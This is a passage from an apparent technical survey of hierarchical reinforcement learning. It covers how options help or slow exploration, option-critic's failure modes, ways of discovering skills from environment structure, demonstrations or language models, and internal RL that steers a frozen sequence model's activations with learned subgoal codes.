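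All these results assume the learner already has its options. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that Brunskill and Li's argument relies on near-optimal options, which are rarely available in practice. Fruit and Lazaric add that the 2014 guarantee covers performance in the option-level problem and doesn't directly give a guarantee for the original task. Their own algorithm must be given limits on the options' rewards and durations in advance. Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues removed that requirement in *Regret Minimization in MDPs with Options without Prior Knowledge*, but their learner still starts with a set of options.

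### Testing the benefits separately

Hierarchy could help by improving exploration, making learning easier, or both. To find out which, Nachum and colleagues used four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor in one task, push an obstacle aside to reach its target in another, and push a small block to a target in the other two. In the hierarchical agents, a higher-level policy gave a new instruction every ten steps, either a position to walk to or which of five lower-level policies to use. These agents did well, while ordinary agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

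The ten-step interval sets how long the robot follows one instruction while it gathers experience, and how many steps of reward the higher-level policy adds up when it learns. The team varied these separately in the best hierarchical method. For learning, any interval longer than one step was enough, and using one mattered most in the corridor and obstacle tasks. For gathering experience, longer intervals tended to help in three tasks and made no difference in the corridor. The robot often made some progress even with a new instruction at every step, so following each instruction for longer couldn't account for the whole advantage.

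The team then trained an ordinary agent, which chose joint movements directly, on batches that took 30 percent of their data from the hierarchical agent's experience and 70 percent from the ordinary agent's own attempts. The ordinary agent did about as well as the hierarchical one in three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, provided that it used multi-step rewards. This standard technique adds up the rewards from several steps, here three, before relying on an estimate of what comes later. Multi-step rewards without the hierarchical agent's data had produced almost no progress, so the improvement came from adding that data. If hierarchy mainly made learning easier, the ordinary agent should have lagged behind even with the data.

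Finally, the team tried to get equally good experience without a hierarchy. One method, Explore & Exploit, trained one agent to maximize the reward and another to walk to randomly chosen positions. Every few steps it picked one of them to control the robot, choosing the reward-seeking agent 80 percent of the time. The other method, Switching Ensemble, trained five reward-seeking agents and switched between them at random. Explore & Exploit matched the hierarchical agents on every task except one of the block-pushing ones, and Switching Ensemble matched them on every task except the one with the obstacle.

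Most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks therefore came from exploration, and the robot didn't need a learned higher-level policy to get it. But the simpler methods don't explore one elementary action at a time either. Both keep the same agent in control for several steps, and they often did much worse when they switched at every step. Explore & Exploit also sends the robot to positions on the floor, a far more useful set of targets than random joint movements, and the researchers chose those targets. The experiment supports exploring with persistent, meaningful behaviour, whether or not a hierarchy produces it. (Repeating one random action, as Dabney and colleagues' agent did, supplies only the persistence.)

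The result on learning may not carry over to GRPO. The robot's agents learn by passing estimated values back from later states to earlier ones, and multi-step rewards shorten that chain. GRPO doesn't pass values back. It gives every token the same score, which makes learning noisy, and fewer decisions would reduce that noise. This fits Kobayashi and colleagues' explanation of why their controller needed long-lasting settings.

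### When correct options slow learning down

Options can slow learning even when each one works perfectly. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, used a four-room grid of 104 cells, with a start in the upper left room and a goal near the lower right corner. They gave one agent the single moves plus four options, each of which followed the best route to one of the four doorways. This agent learned more slowly than one without options.

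Until it first finds the goal, such an agent chooses more or less at random. Each option takes it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal, so to reach the goal it must make at least five good single moves without picking an option along the way. Ignoring slips and detours, the chance of making five particular moves in a row is one in 1,024 with four choices at each step, but one in 32,768 with eight.

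Sutton and colleagues had found the opposite in a very similar grid, where agents with both options and single moves reached the goal much faster, even on the first attempt. Two differences probably explain this. Their options led only to the two doorways of the current room, so the agent had fewer options to choose from. Their goal in the middle of a room was also only about two moves from a doorway, so an unlucky option wasted little time.

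Jong and colleagues found several ways to avoid the harm:

| When and where the options were available | Result |
|---|---|
| Everywhere from the start, with single moves | Slower than no options |
| Only after 20 attempts | Fast improvement once available |
| From the start, but not in the goal's room | Faster than no options |
| Options only outside the goal's room, single moves only inside it | Faster than no options |

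In the last case the agent has much less to explore, because each option leaves it in one of four doorways and it uses single moves in only one room. The search shrinks for the same reason as in the sixty-move example, where the robot used single moves only on the missing stretch.

With optimistic exploration, adding options to the single moves didn't change learning speed, even when an option led straight to the goal from every cell, because the agent tests all the single moves anyway. This is consistent with Fruit and Lazaric's guarantee, since in their analysis the options replace the single moves.

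Jong's team also found that a benefit attributed to options in earlier experiments may have come from experience replay, which means learning repeatedly from stored attempts. Methods that discover options during training often use replay to learn each option's policy. When the team introduced doorway options this way after 20 attempts, learning sped up. It sped up just as much when they replayed the same experience the same number of times without creating any options.

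### Reusing options on later tasks

Neither set of experiments tested options where they should help most. Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure transfer, where an agent reuses its skills on new tasks, and that tasks with sparser rewards may need other kinds of exploration. Their simpler methods worked on four tasks that hierarchical agents could already learn within 10 million steps, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where random exploration almost never earns a reward.

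Transfer matters because an agent usually has to explore to find good options. In the four-room grid, options helped by sparing the agent from exploring three of the rooms in detail. Jong and colleagues point out that an agent that had to discover those options itself would first have to explore the same rooms, which would remove the benefit. They suggest that a useful option must generalize from past experience. For instance, an agent that has crossed several empty rooms might learn to walk straight through the next one.

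Klissarov and colleagues ask how long it takes for the benefits of a hierarchy to outweigh the effort of discovering it. Suppose an agent needs 10 million attempts to find four good options, which then cut each later task from a million attempts to 7,700. By the end of the eleventh task, the options have saved more attempts than it took to find them. If a task would otherwise take $10^{36}$ attempts, the options save more than that on the first task, but the agent can't have found them by solving that task with single moves.

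## Where do useful multi-step actions come from?

An agent that needs options (multi-step actions) to reach a distant reward can't learn them from that reward, because it would have to reach the reward first. Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* that methods that build options from a task's own rewards are unlikely to discover any if single moves rarely reach a reward. Useful options then have to come from another source, such as easier tasks, the layout of the environment, recordings of earlier behaviour, or a language model's general knowledge.

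### Learning options from reward

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced the best-known method for learning options from reward. Option-critic simultaneously trains the policy inside each option, the rule for when each option stops, and the higher-level policy that picks the next option. The designer chooses only the number of options.

The update to an option's policy resembles the ordinary policy gradient: actions that lead to more reward while the option is running become more likely. For the stopping rule, the gradient of the expected return is

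$$-\sum_{s,o}\mu(s,o)\,\frac{\partial \beta_o(s)}{\partial \vartheta}\,A(s,o), \qquad A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s).$$

Here $\beta_o(s)$ is the probability that option $o$ stops in state $s$, $\vartheta$ denotes the stopping rule's parameters, and $\mu(s,o)$ reflects how often the agent arrives in $s$ with $o$ running. $Q(s,o)$ is the value of continuing the option, and $V(s)$ is the value of choosing again. If continuing is worse than choosing again, $A$ is negative and the update makes the option more likely to stop in $s$.

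If option-critic's value estimates start at zero, they stay there until the first reward. Until then, the gradients for its option policies and termination conditions are also zero, so it learns nothing. The same happens in GRPO when every attempt in a group fails.

Another method, skill chaining, works backwards from the goal. The agent first learns an option that reaches the goal from nearby, then one that reaches the area where the first option works, and so on back to the start. This resembles moving the starting point backwards along a known solution. Klissarov and colleagues note that skill chaining needs demonstrations or a separate exploration policy to first reach the goal.

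Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in the four-room grid, where an agent can find the goal by moving at random. It learned about as fast as agents that used only single moves. When the researchers moved the goal after 1,000 attempts, option-critic recovered faster than those agents on average over 350 runs. Its options also tended to stop near doorways, although the researchers hadn't specified that doorways were useful.

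### Why options shrink to one step or take over the task

Option-critic's options often shrink to single moves during training. Single moves are enough to solve any Markov decision process, so maximizing reward does not require long options. If the higher-level policy always picks the option with the highest value, $V(s)$ is the value of the best option, and the current option's advantage $A$ is never positive. Each update then either raises the stopping probability or leaves it unchanged.

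*The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) adds that noisy value estimates alone can make another option look better. In *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017), agents trained on Atari games without any correction quickly reached a stopping probability of 100 percent, so every option lasted one step.

An option can also fail in the opposite way, by running for the whole task. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) attributes this to the same stopping rule, which makes the agent drop a weaker option before it has explored what that option could do. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out that both failures turn option-critic back into ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent either chooses one action at a time or follows a single policy for the whole task.

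Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to $A$ to try to keep options from shrinking to one step, and Harb and colleagues later justified such a term as a penalty for the effort of deciding what to do next. Suppose the current option is worth 0.80 and the best alternative 0.85. $A$ is then −0.05, so the agent learns to stop the current option. Adding 0.1 raises the total to +0.05, so the agent learns to continue it. A term that is too small still leaves one-step options, and one that is too large can keep a poor option running.

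| Switching cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

These are final game scores from one version of Harb and colleagues' method. A deliberation cost of 0.02 gave the best score in all four games, but in Breakout a cost of 0.03 was worse than none. The right setting also depends on the size of a game's rewards. A3C, the method without options that they built on, has higher published scores in three of the four games, although those tests used different starting positions.

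Harutyunyan and colleagues removed the task reward from the stopping rule. They trained each option to stop in a small, predictable set of states, which in practice were states the agent visited often. But the policies inside the options still learned from the task reward, so the method doesn't help an agent find its first reward.

Option-critic can improve with more options, but the improvement may not come from options lasting several steps. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, forced every option to stop after one step and found that the benefit remained. In a four-room grid with a penalty for each move, going from one option to eight cut the average journey from 963 steps to 122 with one-step options, and from 963 to 117 with learned stopping rules. In the original version, with a reward only at the goal, learned stopping helped with two options and hurt with eight.

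Liu and Jing trace the benefit to a fault in how the original algorithm explores inside each option. Its settings are so extreme that a result slightly better than expected can raise an action's probability from 25 to over 99.9 percent in a single update. The option then almost never tries anything else in that state. In one version of the grid, a typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 59 percent of states. Adding options didn't make any of them better, but it made them much less likely to all be wrong in the same state. With eight options, all of them were wrong in 4 percent of states.

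Fixing the fault worked as well as adding options. In the grid with a reward only at the goal, an agent with one option took 307 steps on average to reach the goal, and an agent with eight took 56. When Liu and Jing made the single option choose a random action 10 percent of the time during the second half of training, the agent took 55 steps, even with this randomness turned off for the test. Their results concern one algorithm in small environments, but they show that adding options can improve an agent for reasons unrelated to temporal abstraction.

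### Building options from the environment's layout

An agent can learn which states lead to which before it finds any reward. Many methods look for bottlenecks, such as a doorway between two rooms or a key that opens a new part of a game, and build an option to reach each one. An early method compared successful and unsuccessful attempts and picked out states that appeared mainly in the successful ones. Because this method needs successful attempts, it can't help an agent find its first reward.

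Other methods need only a map of which states lead to which. *Betweenness* measures how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states:

$$b(v) = \sum_{s \ne t \ne v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}},$$

where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number that pass through $v$. If a single doorway joins two rooms of 25 cells each, there are 1,225 pairs of cells, and 625 of them are in different rooms. Every path between those 625 pairs goes through the doorway, so it scores far higher than a typical cell. Klissarov and colleagues warn that most bottleneck methods need an explicit map and don't scale well to large or continuous environments.

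Jinnai and colleagues instead build options that help a random walk reach every state sooner. The average time this takes, from the worst starting point, is the expected cover time. For a map with $n$ states, it is at most about

$$\frac{n^2 \ln n}{\lambda_2},$$

where $\lambda_2$ measures how well connected the map is. (It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix called the normalized graph Laplacian.) Their method gives each state a number, chosen so that neighbouring states have similar numbers. It then adds options that travel in both directions between the states with the lowest and highest numbers, and repeats the calculation with this new link in place.

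In a four-room grid, eight such options raised $\lambda_2$ from 0.023 to 0.065, which cuts the upper limit on cover time by nearly two-thirds. The measured cover time fell by about 39%, from 1,094.8 steps to 672.0. The reduction in elementary moves may be smaller, because the theory treats an option as a single link on the map however many moves it takes.

In most of the tests, the agent either received the map or explored at random before training. In another test, the agent built its map during training, adding four options at a time. It reliably found the goal in a large maze where an agent with only single moves did not. This offers a way out of the circularity because each set of options can take the agent to new places from which it can extend its map, though it still can't build an option to a place it has never seen.

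The method also assumes that the agent can travel both ways along every link. This holds in corridors, but not in a combination lock where a wrong turn ends the run, or in text that a model can only add to. Covering every state is also infeasible for text, since the number of states grows exponentially with length. Newer versions use neural networks to estimate the structure without an explicit map, and Klissarov and colleagues report that they work in Atari games and three-dimensional navigation. But these versions still need some way to tell which distant states matter.

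### Cutting demonstrations into skills

Recordings of competent behaviour already contain useful action sequences, but a learner has to work out where each one starts and ends. CompILE, which Thomas Kipf and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a neural network to divide each demonstration into segments and give each segment a code, known as a latent variable. A second network learns to reproduce the segment's actions from its code and the states the agent saw. Segments that do similar things can then share a code, and a new agent can choose among the codes as options. In the team's experiments, an agent that did this could learn from rewards that were too sparse for agents without the learned skills.

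Reproducing demonstrations accurately doesn't guarantee useful skills. One skill per action can reproduce them perfectly, and so can one skill per complete demonstration. Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, therefore look for skills that also describe the demonstrations briefly. Their method, LOVE, measures the length of the description as

$$\text{code length} = n_s \times H(z),$$

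where $n_s$ is the average number of skills per demonstration and $H(z)$ is the entropy of the choice of skill. The formula penalizes both long strings of short skills and a large, evenly used collection of skills.

Suppose each demonstration consists of three ten-move routines, and each routine is equally likely to be any of four. If all four elementary moves are equally common, describing the thirty moves one at a time takes $30 \times 2 = 60$ bits. With the four routines as skills, it takes $3 \times 2 = 6$ bits. Using 64 skills that each replay a complete demonstration also takes $1 \times \log_2 64 = 6$ bits, but they would be much worse options for a new task, since an agent could only repeat a whole demonstration.

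*Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) rules out the larger set by limiting the number of skills, and after training it keeps only the skills it used often enough.

The compression criterion also has some theoretical support, because Li and colleagues derive the same objective from their analysis of when skills make learning easier. But compression doesn't help much when solutions share few useful parts.

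### Merging common pairs of actions

Yunis and colleagues found a much simpler way to cut up demonstrations, using byte-pair encoding, the method that builds language models' tokens from characters. It repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. If a robot's actions are continuous, such as forces at its joints, the researchers first group similar actions and give each group its own symbol.

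For example, take two demonstrations in a grid, with U for up, R for right and L for left:

| Step | First demonstration | Second demonstration | Most common pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | U U R U U R | U U R L U U | U then U, four times |
| After one merge | UU R UU R | UU R L UU | UU then R, three times |
| After two merges | UUR UUR | UUR L UU | No pair appears twice |

Two merges reduce twelve symbols to five. Yunis and colleagues then keep only a small set of skills, choosing the longest allowed ones first. If the set can hold two skills of up to three moves each, this example would keep UUR and UU. The move to the left would be lost, so the new agent could never solve a task that required it.

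In the experiments, extracting sixteen skills from demonstrations of a four-legged robot in a maze took about three seconds, while two methods based on neural networks took about two hours and 36 hours. Early in training, an agent using the sixteen skills explored much more of the maze than agents using either neural-network method or single actions. Those other agents mostly scored zero on the robot tasks. Skills extracted from just 1 percent of the demonstrations also worked in a different maze.

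But the skills are macroactions, fixed sequences of actions that can't respond to what the robot observes, which can be a disadvantage. A method that used the robot's observations performed very well on a kitchen task whose demonstrations closely matched what the robot had to do, but it struggled in the mazes, where the demonstrations were less similar to the task. In the largest maze, some runs of the byte-pair method explored widely and still scored zero, which suggests that finding the reward wasn't the only difficulty.

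### Asking a language model for skills

A language model can supply knowledge about a task that isn't in the agent's experience. Klissarov and colleagues describe methods in which the model gives feedback on behaviour, writes a reward as code, or acts as the policy. A language model can also help split demonstrations into segments. The 2024 method that limits the number of skills starts with a split the model proposes for each demonstration, then merges segments into reusable skills.

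MaestroMotif (Klissarov et al., 2025) uses a language model to train skills for NetHack, a dungeon game with very sparse rewards. People describe each skill, such as going down to the next level. The model compares pairs of game events and picks the one that fits the description better, and these choices become a reward for training that skill. The model also writes code that decides when each skill may start and stop, and code that combines the skills for a new task. The combined skills outperformed agents trained specifically for the test tasks.

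This avoids the circularity by giving each skill its own reward, which the agent can earn long before it completes the whole task. It depends on people choosing useful skills and on the language model judging them correctly. Each skill must also be easy enough to learn from its reward. If the agent almost never goes down a level by chance, a reward for doing so is sparse too, unless the model's judgements also reward partial progress.

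Some language-model agents store skills as written instructions that they can reuse and revise. *SkillZip* (2026) shortens these instructions by defining repeated parts once and referring back to them. Unlike byte-pair encoding, it is not allowed to delete a rule just because the rule appears only once. This safeguard is sensible for sparse-reward tasks, where success can depend on a rule the agent rarely needs. But the compression uses no new attempts or rewards, so it can only reorganize what the agent has already written down.

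### Recombining old skills and learning new ones

Skills extracted from past behaviour have the same limitation, whatever the extraction method. The demonstrations in Yunis and colleagues' mazes came from a robot that could already walk. The extracted skills were stretches of walking and turning, so the new agent had to find a route but not learn to walk. If every recording had shown a robot that couldn't turn left, merging its actions would have produced a left turn only by luck.

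Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot that has a reliable skill for opening doors but encounters a stuck one. The door may need an unusual push and jiggle that the skill doesn't include. The robot can use its other skills to reach the door, so it doesn't also have to search for a route. But it still has to find the new movement by trying single moves, and a robot that can choose only among its old skills may never open the door.

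## Can a sequence model's own activations supply the multi-step actions?

An agent's next move is easier to predict if you know where the agent is going. A sequence model that learns to predict the moves in recorded behaviour may therefore come to represent the agent's current destination, even if nobody has labelled it. Kobayashi and colleagues look for multi-step actions in these internal representations instead of dividing the recordings into segments. They then run reinforcement learning on the multi-step actions they find, which they call internal RL.

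### Familiar pieces in an unfamiliar order

In both of the team's tasks, an agent must step on coloured cells in a set order. It earns a reward of 1 if it completes the whole sequence and 0 otherwise, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the attempt. The agent sees the layout and its own position but not the order, so it can learn the order only from the reward. The layout changes with every attempt, while the order stays the same.

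| | Grid | Simulated ant |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 7 by 7 cells, four of them walls | 4 by 4 cells, one of them a wall |
| Colours | 8 | 4 |
| Elementary action | One of four moves | Forces at eight leg joints |
| Time limit | 100 steps | 500 steps |
| Routes in pretraining | 16, with six colours each | 16, with three colours each |
| Test route | 12 colours | 4 colours |

The ant is a four-legged robot in a physics simulator, and it has to coordinate its legs just to reach the next cell. An attempt also ends if the ant enters a wall or its body rises or drops too far.

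The pretraining routes in the grid consist of four pairs of colours. If we number the colours from 0 to 7, the pairs are 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7, and each route strings three pairs together. After any given pair, only two of the other three ever come next:

| Pair just completed | Next pair in pretraining | Next pair in the test route |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 4–5 or 6–7 | 2–3 |
| 2–3 | 0–1 or 6–7 | 4–5 |
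| 4–5 | 0–1 or 2–3 | 6–7 |
| 6–7 | 2–3 or 4–5 | 0–1 |

The 16 pretraining routes are all the three-pair routes that these transitions allow. The test route is 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 0–1, 2–3. It is twice as long as any pretraining route, and none of its five transitions between pairs appears in the pretraining data. The ant task has the same design, with single colours instead of pairs. Its test route (0, 1, 2, 3) is only one colour longer than the pretraining routes, but none of its three transitions appears in them.

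The task is therefore hard because the combinations are unfamiliar, as well as because the route is long. A model that imitates its data well has learned to go somewhere else wherever the test route requires a new transition, so it rarely makes the required choice at those points. Suppose the model starts the grid route with the right pair a quarter of the time and otherwise fails only at the five transitions. A success rate of one in a million would then mean that it gets each transition right about 8 percent of the time. The true rate per transition may be higher, because the model can also go wrong in other ways on a route longer than any it has seen.

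### What the activations contain

For the grid, a program computed shortest routes and recorded an agent following them. For the ant, the team trained an agent with PPO, told it which direction to go from each cell, and rewarded it for moving that way. The ant therefore learned to walk from frequent rewards, before the sparse-reward problem began.

The team then trained small sequence models from scratch to predict the next action in these recordings, and in some cases the next observation too. The recordings aren't labelled with the route the agent is following or the colour it is heading for. The grid models were six-layer transformers, and the ant models had eight recurrent layers.

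To test whether the grid models represent the current subgoal, the researchers trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict it from the residual stream, the running vector of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. Accuracy rose from 30 percent in the early layers to about 50 percent around the middle of the network, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four pairs. No probe could be right every time, because an agent heading for red may start with the same moves as one heading for green.

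A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose actions. The team tested this by changing the activations. They added a controller halfway through the network, which changes the residual stream $e_t$ at step $t$ to

$$\hat e_t = e_t + U_g\, e_t,$$

where $U_g$ is a matrix for subgoal $g$. They froze the model and trained one matrix for each subgoal on recordings that now carried the correct labels. By switching between these matrices, they could make the model complete longer routes in new combinations.

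A matrix stays the same until the agent reaches the subgoal, but its effect depends on the current activations, which depend on what the agent observes. The agent can therefore steer around a wall in a layout it has never encountered, where a fixed sequence of moves would fail. The controllers worked better when the base model had trained for longer and when its training included some prediction of observations. They also worked when the base model had learned from agents that sometimes moved at random.

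### Finding the subgoals without labels

Nobody knows the true subgoals for most behaviour, so the team built a metacontroller. This second network attaches to the frozen model and learns from unlabelled recordings when to switch and which matrix to apply.

At each step, an encoder proposes a code of eight numbers. It draws them from a normal distribution whose mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\Sigma_t$ it calculates from the activations. A switching unit outputs a gate $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the proposed code $\tilde z_t$ with the one already in use:

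$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}.$$

If the gate is 1, the new code replaces the old one, and if it is 0, the old code stays. A decoder then turns $z_t$ into the matrix that changes the residual stream.

The encoder uses the whole recording, including later steps, because an agent's destination often becomes clear only as it gets closer. The switching unit uses only past activations and the current code, so it can still determine when to switch during a live attempt, when later steps haven't happened yet.

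The metacontroller learns by minimizing

$$\sum_t \Big[-\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_t,\Sigma_t)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is small when the frozen model, with the controller attached, gives a high probability to the recorded action $a_t$ after the observations $o_{1:t}$. The second term is a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, for how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1 for each number in the code.

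Without the penalty, the encoder could use what it sees of the future to put each next action into the code. The penalty grows with the amount of information the encoder sends. When the gate is closed, the proposed code has no effect, so the encoder can output the standard normal distribution and incur no penalty. Suppose an agent makes ten moves towards one of four equally likely destinations. Identifying the destination takes at least 2 bits. Setting the code once adds those 2 bits to the penalty, while sending the same information at every move adds 20. The penalty therefore favours codes that last, although the formula doesn't directly limit the number of switches.

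After training, the gate stayed close to 0 or 1, and it opened almost exactly when the agent in the recording changed subgoal. This happened even for the ant, whose movements are continuous.

The researchers also tested whether a code has the same meaning in different situations. They let the ant move under random codes, saved those that were active when it reached a given colour, and reused them in new layouts. In one test, they switched to a "go to blue" code at step 30, when the ant might already be heading elsewhere. The share of attempts that reached blue rose from 23 to 36 percent. In another test, they switched to the code for colour 1 just after the ant had reached colour 0, a transition absent from pretraining, and success rose from 10 to 24 percent.

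These gains show that the codes still help in new layouts, at new moments, and in an unfamiliar order. But even with the right code, the ant failed the unfamiliar transition about three times in four. The team points out that the saved codes came from noisy sampling in other layouts, so they may not have been the best codes for those colours. Reinforcement learning can search for better ones.

### Why the base model stays frozen

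The codes matched the subgoals only when the base model stayed frozen. The researchers varied $\alpha$ to see how prediction accuracy depends on how much information the codes carry. With a frozen model, there was a point where slightly more information made the predictions much more accurate, and at that point the switches lined up with the subgoals. A wide range of $\alpha$ values led to the same solution.

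When the researchers trained the base model and the metacontroller together, this pattern disappeared. For most values of $\alpha$, the metacontroller set one code at the start of the recording and never changed it. The researchers conclude that pretraining builds a representation that suits multi-step actions, and that freezing the model preserves it.

One reason for the single switch may be that there are only 16 pretraining routes. A code that identifies one complete route needs 4 bits, whereas three codes that each identify one of four pairs need 6 bits in total. Unlike a frozen model, a base model that is still training can learn to follow a code for a whole route, and the penalty then favours that solution. The experiments didn't test this explanation, but a similar problem arose in developing LOVE, with skills that replay whole demonstrations. A code for a whole pretraining route is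 of little use here because none of those routes contains any of the new transitions.

Pretraining alone doesn't prevent the problem. Joint training started from random weights in the grid and from the pretrained model for the ant, and the subgoals disappeared in both. The evidence on how $\alpha$ affects the switches is fairly limited, because it comes from one pretrained model per environment, with ten runs at each setting, and the researchers judged by eye whether switches matched subgoals.

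### Reinforcement learning on the codes

The encoder can't run during a live attempt because it needs the rest of the recording. Internal RL replaces it with a policy, a small recurrent network that takes the activations so far and selects a code. The decoder turns the code into a matrix, and the frozen model samples elementary actions with that matrix in place. After each action, the switching unit processes the new activations. The code stays the same until the unit's output reaches a threshold, and then the policy selects another.

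Reinforcement learning trains only this policy and treats the frozen model, the decoder and the switching unit as part of the environment. The policy outputs a code, then receives the activations at the next switch and any reward earned in between. In Sutton and colleagues' terms, each code is an option that can start anywhere. The frozen model with its added matrix is the policy inside the option, and the switching unit determines when the option stops.

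This leaves far fewer numbers to choose than controlling the residual stream directly would. The stream has 256 dimensions, so changing it at every step of a 100-step attempt would mean choosing up to 25,600 numbers. If the policy picks one eight-number code for each of the six pairs in the grid route, it chooses 48 numbers.

The penalty from the previous stage pulled the codes towards a standard normal distribution, so random draws from that distribution tend to be meaningful codes. An untrained policy can therefore send the agent to one colour after another, in varying orders. If each random code led the agent through one of the four pairs with equal probability and without mistakes, six codes would complete the test route about once in 4,096 attempts. The steering tests suggest that real codes are much less reliable than that, at least for the ant.

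### What learned and what did not

Internal RL reached a high success rate on both tasks, and none of the other methods learned within a million attempts.

| Method | Early successes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internal RL | Highest rate of all the methods | Learned both tasks |
| Reinforcement learning on elementary actions | About one in a million attempts | Did not learn |
| Internal RL with a new code at every step | High rate | Did not learn |
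| Internal RL after joint training | Close to zero | Did not learn |
| CompILE | Close to zero | Did not learn |

The team ran each method 30 times in each environment, three times for each of ten pretrained models, and compared the medians. For the ant, they divided the success rates by 70 percent, the recorded agent's success rate on the test route, so a score of 100 percent means success in 70 percent of attempts.

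The method that trained on elementary actions was a variant of GRPO. Every attempt in an experiment has the same required order, so the trainer compared each attempt with the whole batch instead of with a separate group for each question. In a batch of 1,024 attempts, a lone success would get an advantage of about 31. But at a success rate of one in a million, only about one batch in a thousand contains a success, and the limit on each update restricts what the policy can learn from it.

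The one-in-a-million figure may not apply equally to both tasks. In the steering test, the ant made the unfamiliar transition from colour 0 to colour 1 in 10 percent of attempts without help. If it made each of the three new transitions that often, and started with the right colour a quarter of the time, it would complete the route about once in 4,000 attempts. A million attempts would then include about 250 successes, and failure to learn from them would suggest a problem with credit assignment as much as with exploration. This estimate is rough, because the other two transitions may be much harder, or the steering test may have used a looser criterion for success. But the researchers report that some of the failed methods sometimes earned rewards during training and still did not improve.

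CompILE, which also divides recordings into segments and gives each a code, is the closest earlier method in the comparison. The team gave it the same kind of sequence model, but had it find segments from the raw observations instead of the pretrained model's activations. CompILE helped an agent learn from sparse rewards in its original experiments, so its failure here may be specific to this adaptation or these tasks. The comparison suggests that the pretrained activations made the subgoals easier to find, although CompILE also chooses where segments end in a different way.

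### Why finding the reward was not enough

The version that picked a new code at every step began reinforcement learning with a high success rate but didn't improve on it. The chart's scale is logarithmic, so even this high rate may have been a small share of attempts. To give this version a fair chance, the team had forced the gate open from the start of metacontroller training so that the codes could adapt to constant switching.

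The team attributes the failure to credit assignment. After a success in the grid, this version may have to assign credit among up to 100 choices, while a policy that picks one code for each pair has six.

But forcing the gate open during metacontroller training also changes what the codes represent. They may describe the next move rather than a destination, which would make the policy's task harder for reasons other than the number of choices. A more precise test would take the codes from normal training and hold them for just as long during each attempt, but score every step as a separate choice. Nachum and colleagues separated exploration from learning in a similar way in their robot experiments.

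### How long-lasting codes reduce noise

Kobayashi and colleagues support their explanation by calculating how noisy the updates are. They compare internal RL with another way to train the same policy, in which the trainer scores every elementary action and passes the gradient back through the frozen model to the code.

Suppose the policy outputs an average code $\mu(s)$, where $s$ is the history so far, and adds random noise $\epsilon$ with a fixed variance. If an attempt has $M$ switches at times $t_1, \dots, t_M$ and ends with reward $r$, internal RL makes the update

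$$r \sum_{m=1}^{M} \epsilon_{t_m}\,\nabla_\phi\, \mu(s_{t_m}),$$

where $\phi$ denotes the policy's parameters. If the random noise led to a successful attempt, the update moves the average code in the direction of that noise. The trainer doesn't need to know which elementary actions the code produced.

The alternative replaces each $\epsilon_{t_m}$ with a sum over all the elementary actions taken while that code was active:

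$$r \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big[\sum_{t=t_m}^{t_{m+1}-1} \nabla_z \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z_{t_m})\Big] \nabla_\phi\, \mu(s_{t_m}).$$

Each term in the inner sum measures how a small change in the code would have altered the probability of the action taken at that step. The frozen model samples its actions, so each term contains randomness unrelated to whether the code was a good choice. If a code lasts 100 steps and each term has about the same variance, the variance of the sum is about 100 times that of one term.

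To compare the two updates, the team assumes a single switch, in which the policy picks one code at the start and keeps it throughout. The noise in the internal update then grows with the number of dimensions in the code, but not with the number of elementary actions. The other update gets noisier with more actions and with more numbers in each action, such as the forces at the ant's eight joints. However, it uses information about how the code affects each action, which internal RL treats as unknown. The argument therefore favours internal RL when codes have few dimensions and each lasts for many actions.

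The single switch leaves out a problem in the test routes, where all six codes in an attempt get the same reward and the trainer needs several attempts to learn which of them mattered. The update therefore contains six noisy terms instead of one. With a new code at every step, that number can reach 100, which is consistent with the failure of the version with the gate forced open. But the team's calculation doesn't cover that case, and they didn't test the alternative method.

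### How far the results reach

The tasks suit the method unusually well because they consist of subgoals that an agent can reuse in any order. The penalty is based on the same assumption, since it compares each new code with a distribution that doesn't depend on earlier codes. The researchers say that this encourages reusable parts and matches their tasks. In a task where most orders cannot work, for example because the agent must find a key before opening a door, drawing codes independently would waste many attempts. A policy could learn to avoid those orders, but only after it had earned some rewards.

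The metacontroller also needs cleaner recordings than the base models do. The base models formed useful representations even when the recorded agents sometimes moved at random, but the metacontroller found better codes as the recordings came closer to ideal behaviour, so the team removed the random moves from the grid data. For the ant, they recorded the agent's average action at each step instead of a random sample. Recordings of people or less skilled agents would contain detours and changes of mind, and the experiments don't show how well the switching unit would work on those.

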